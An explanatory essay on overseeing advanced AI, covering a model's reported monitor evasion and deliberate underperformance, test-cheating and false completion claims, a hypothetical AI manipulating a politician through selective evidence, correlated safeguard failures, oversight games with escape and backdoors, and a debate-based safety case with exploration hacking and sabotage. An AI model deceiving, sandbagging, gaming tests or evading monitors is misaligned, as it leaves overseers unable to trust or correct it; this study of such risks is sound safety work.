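OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which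 Astra was asked to evade monitors.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and considers Astra the better aligned model. That may well be right, but less revealing reasoning would also have reduced the number of flags, to the extent that they depended on reading the model's reasoning.

OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. That need could grow as companies change how they build models. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed did not necessarily think this had made Astra itself harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would extend the technique until people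 could not read models' reasoning steps at all. An overseer of such a model would have no readable reasoning to consult if a probe or an activation description was wrong.

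## Questions that resist checking, and combinations of safeguards

A company could use every safeguard described so far and still have no exact test for whether to deploy a new model. It can confirm that the model passed its evaluations and that a probe found few signs of deception, but it has to judge whether those results mean the model will behave well in use. It can't safely settle that question by deploying the model and waiting to see whether it causes serious harm.

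Tests also cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) examines what AI agents did in a recent security incident. Standard alignment tests don't measure most of that behaviour, and safety researchers had not flagged it as especially concerning.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call judgements of this sort hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts agree on the result. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, though people may still do it well. For example, almost anyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, but nobody can define exactly what makes something look like one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, because approval is then a poor guide to whether the work is right.

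### How good research can add up to a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan for automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Each generation of AI agents would help study the next. The result would be an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new generation is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

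One way is through errors that reviewers miss, since training on human approval removes only the ones they notice. Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 60 conspicuous ones and 10% of the 40 subtle ones, so 42 get through. Training then removes nine tenths of the conspicuous errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find about 9 errors instead of 58, so the work looks far better, but about 37 errors still get through. If training also produces new subtle errors because they win approval, the number that get through can rise above the original 42.

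AI agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people can read carefully, and people may not be able to understand some of their arguments.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that current models produce misleading work, but not that it gets past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

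An assessment can also fail when every piece of research in it is correct within its limits. In the paper's example, ten research papers each provide evidence that the new model is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, so they all fail if that theory is wrong.

The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose the overseer starts with even odds that the model is scheming. Each paper would certainly come out favourable if the model were safe, and would do so half the time if it were scheming. Ten independent favourable papers have a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that all the papers would then come out favourable whatever the model was like. The probability of ten favourable papers from a scheming model becomes

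0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

The likelihood ratio falls to about 10, and the chance of scheming is about 9%. A hundred more papers built on the same theory would barely change that figure.

The overseer could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would make shared assumptions easier to find. But if an agent picks the papers, the overseer has to trust its choice.

Human research has these problems too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments lack this slow correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They offer no measurements, and nobody knows how the rate of undetected errors in automated research would compare with the human rate.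 But the errors shared by model judges from different companies, described earlier, support their concern about correlated errors.

### Two remedies and some replies

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks. In the first, generalisation, the developer trains an agent on similar tasks that people can mark and hopes the skill carries over. For example, the developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a new experiment that shows whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. To find out whether the skill carried over, the developer would also have to judge the new experiment, which people do badly.

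The second remedy is scalable oversight, including debate, which splits a hard judgement into smaller ones. Some of these remain fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately faulty model reveals about the model awaiting approval. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that holds for alignment research is an open question. The separate judgements must also be recombined. Debate does this by deduction, but a safety assessment combines probabilities whose errors are correlated, and existing protocols have no satisfactory method for that.

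*Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful about automation. It reports that Claude already writes almost all research code for the alignment team at Anthropic, its developer, and reads most of the transcripts. The change has been gradual, so developers can adapt their safeguards step by step. The essay accepts that fuzzy tasks, such as choosing worthwhile research, might become a bottleneck. Small steps help if developers find the mistakes in one step before taking the next, but Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about mistakes that developers don't find in time.

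In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) separates empirical from conceptual work. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can do so only by thinking about it. Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help a great deal with automating the rest.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives some support to the empirical half of this view, with results on ten alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper includes the caution, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Progress on measurable failures would give an overseer better evidence, but someone would still have to decide what to conclude from all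 the evidence.

### Earned trust and omitted evidence

An AI can also mislead an overseer without making a false claim that a check could catch. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI's influence is likely to come from its record of good advice and its choice of which evidence to show, and that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman.

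The post describes a hypothetical AI that wants a busy politician to distrust a longtime human adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, but the AI was right, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now a think-tank report criticises the adviser, constituents complain, and the chief of staff mentions the adviser's absences. Much of this material comes from the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician has no reason to doubt the case against the adviser more than the many surprising claims that turned out to be true.

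Distrust also puts people at a competitive disadvantage, because those who check everything will move more slowly than those who don't. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, one of them deliberately harmful, and checking each takes an hour. The overseer would have to spend 950 hours checking to have a 95% chance of finding the harmful one, while a rival who checks nothing gets 999 good recommendations without spending any of that time. An overseer can improve on random checks by concentrating on decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, since an AI that would lie only when the stakes were high could still have a good record on minor matters.

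The post deliberately assumes a pessimistic case in which the AI is trying hard to make people believe particular falsehoods, different AIs collude, and nobody has prepared defences. Its author also admits not having strongly justified the claim that highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest will often be enough to mislead people. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit that claim, since a persuader's effect was closely related to the number of accurate claims it made.

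Selective reporting can remove most of the value of evidence even when every reported result is true. Suppose an experiment comes out favourable 60% of the time if a system is safe and 40% of the time if it is unsafe. Ten independent favourable results would have a likelihood ratio of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, in favour of safety. But if the model ran 30 experiments and reported only ten favourable ones, the ratio would be about 1.2, because an unsafe system would produce at least ten favourable results about 82% of the time and a safe system almost always would. Rerunning any of the ten reported analyses would reveal nothing wrong.

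The safeguards in earlier sections differ in whether they can reach the other 20 experiments:

| Safeguard | Can it expose omitted evidence? |
|---|---|
| Checkable claims | Only if the overseer, and not the model, lists the results that the claim requires |
| Fixed evaluation procedure | Yes, for experiments that the overseer specified in advance |
| Critic | Yes, if it can search the full records and looks for omissions as well as errors |
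| Debate | Yes, if the opponent has the missing evidence and a reason to present it |
| Cross-examination | Sometimes, by asking what else the model tried, but a consistent denial passes |
| Restricted communication | No, and a shorter limit makes the model leave more out |
| Checks on internal states | Perhaps, if a tool reveals that the model is taking an unreported result into account |

In most rows, success depends on access to records that the model cannot edit. If software logs all 30 experiments and the overseer draws ten at random, ten favourable results again have a likelihood ratio of 58. The log still leaves out experiments that the model chose never to run.

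The forum post proposes letting AIs with conflicting goals expose each other's lies, and preventing copies of one AI from coordinating through a large shared memory. It says these measures probably won't be enough, because a listener who sees one AI expose another may dismiss the lie as an ordinary mistake or transfer all their trust to the AI that exposed it.

### Arguments that only sound right

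Some decisions depend on philosophical or strategic questions, such as how much risk to people alive today is justified by a future benefit, or whether a developer should slow down. Training a model on grades from professional philosophers encourages judge hacking, because it also rewards arguments whose flaws the philosophers miss.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* proposes such grading as part of an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers evaluate AIs' philosophical competence and so help create AIs that are better at philosophy than people are now. This could work if philosophers can recognise better philosophy than they can write. But if philosophers reward a plausible mistake early on, and the resulting AIs help grade their successors, later AIs could inherit the mistake and it could carry more authority each time.

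A developer could instead try to make models good at reaching correct conclusions but bad at arguing for false ones. One way would be to penalize a model whenever a judge approved its argument for a provably wrong conclusion, though such cases would be difficult to find.

Mathematics and science can supply many questions with checkable answers, but a trick that works in philosophy, such as shifting the meaning of "harm" between two premises, may never come up in those fields. A model might also learn to avoid persuasive falsehoods only on questions that have provable answers. Researchers could plant flaws in philosophical arguments, but a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and somebody already knows how to spot any flaw that is planted. For strategic questions, past decisions have known outcomes, but there are few comparable cases, and a good decision can turn out badly by chance.

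The problem is easier to measure than to train away. A model could write its best arguments for a set of philosophical claims and for their exact opposites, with different philosophers judging each side. If they approved 80% of the claims and 70% of the opposites, they would have approved both sides in at least half of the pairs. If exactly one side of each pair is true, the false acceptance rate would be at least 50%. The developer still couldn't use the test to decide which argument to penalise, because it doesn't show which side was wrong.

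### Safeguards that fail together

An overseer who cannot rely fully on any one safeguard can use several and approve only what passes them all. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of wrong answers. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If they all fail on the same answers, it is still 20%. The table includes two cases in between.

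| How the three checks fail | Wrong answers that pass all three, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 8 |
| Every answer that passes two also passes the third, though each pair looks independent | 40 |
| Half of each check's misses are common to all three, and the rest are independent | about 101 |
| On exactly the same answers | 200 |

In the second row, 4% of wrong answers get past both checks in any pair, the rate expected if the checks were independent. An overseer who compared the checks two at a time would find no correlation and underestimate false acceptance by a factor of five. Bowkis and colleagues warn about dependencies of this kind among research papers.

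Very different safeguards can share a weakness. If a model sincerely believes something false, the error may get past cross-examination, a probe for lying, and a critic that is a copy of the model. Adding a fourth check that depends on what the model believes would do little. Searching a reliable source or running an experiment would help more, because those can catch the error even when the model believes it.

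The overseer can estimate the combined miss rate by running all three checks on answers already known to be wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.8% takes about 373 such answers, none of which passes all three checks. These answers also have to resemble the wrong answers the model will produce, and training can change what those are like. If training rewards wrong answers that pass, later errors will be concentrated where all three checks fail.

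Combining safeguards, like repeating checks, leads to more correct work being rejected. Three safeguards that each independently reject 10% of correct answers together reject 27% of them.

### Overseeing a stronger model in four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They had language models play four games between a Guard, representing the overseer, and Houdini, representing the system trying to escape oversight. For each game, they fitted lines relating a model's skill in each role to its general ability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings.

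They then modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Oversight succeeds only if every step does, so

success over n steps = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the Guard's chance of winning that step. Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them. Four steps with an 85% chance each succeed 52% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 Elo points, using the best number of steps for each game. A model 400 points ahead of another would be expected to win about 10 of every 11 comparisons between them.

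| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify one secret killer through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's lead means little because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations. The models spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and even the strongest is now long out of date. Multiplying probabilities across steps assumes that the steps fail independently, but Engels and colleagues caution that real steps might depend on each other in ways that make errors better or worse.

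The games' rules also differ from those of approval decisions. In Backdoor Code, Houdini wins if its altered program passes the original tests and fails on an input that Houdini chose, and the Guard doesn't notice. A Guard that flagged every program would therefore always win, whereas a real overseer also has to approve good code. More capable models won more often as Houdini because they produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect than the ones from weaker models. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. In all these games, researchers told the models to deceive, and none of the models had trained against the Guard.

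The trends may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues recommend procedures in which, as in Debate, extra ability helps the overseer more than the model under review. This advice seems sensible, though a judge's improvement on their short quizzes is weak evidence of how well it could assess a safety argument.

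### What a debate would have to establish before deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a safety case that relied on debate training would need. They consider a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, returns something like a research paper, and is then reset. The main danger is that it sabotages research, for example by producing false results.

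The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays below a set limit during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim fails if the agent avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule it out, which they describe as a major gap.

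The second claim compares debate with an imaginary procedure, impractical to run, that would examine every possible argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about each. The developer has to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this procedure and that the procedure would usually be right. Reaching nearly the same answers requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and probably also requires the arguments to be stable, as in prover-estimator debate. For the procedure to be usually right, the judges, or models simulating them, must not make large systematic errors. The right answer must also be one that a model can justify step by step, as in doubly-efficient debate.

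To support the third claim, the developer continues debate training during deployment. This works only in low-stakes settings, where the few bad decisions the agent can make before the next update do limited damage.

The fourth claim depends on counting errors, so correlation matters again. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are wrong on average, and sabotage requires 30 wrong actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is less than one in a million. But an agent could keep the same average by making 30 errors in one run out of three and none in the other two. Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the data centre to prevent errors from accumulating across runs, and note that the agent might interfere with the reset or coordinate without communicating.

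They also propose debating the finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the paper has a flaw that the judge never recognises.

Selective evidence is a weak point here too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims may not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading. Debating the agent's individual actions as it prepares the paper would help somewhat, because those actions include running the experiments it left out of the paper.

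*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for tending to present safety cases as justifications after development. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides how people reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies the training, the isolated data centre and the continued checks during use.

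Buhl and colleagues hope that combining the debate argument with behavioural tests and evidence from inside the model could produce a decent case even if each argument has flaws. The developer would then have to show that the flaws are independent. Buhl and colleagues also say that the debate argument is not strong with current techniques and does not cover high-stakes uses, where a single wrong action could do unacceptable harm before the developer could retrain the model.
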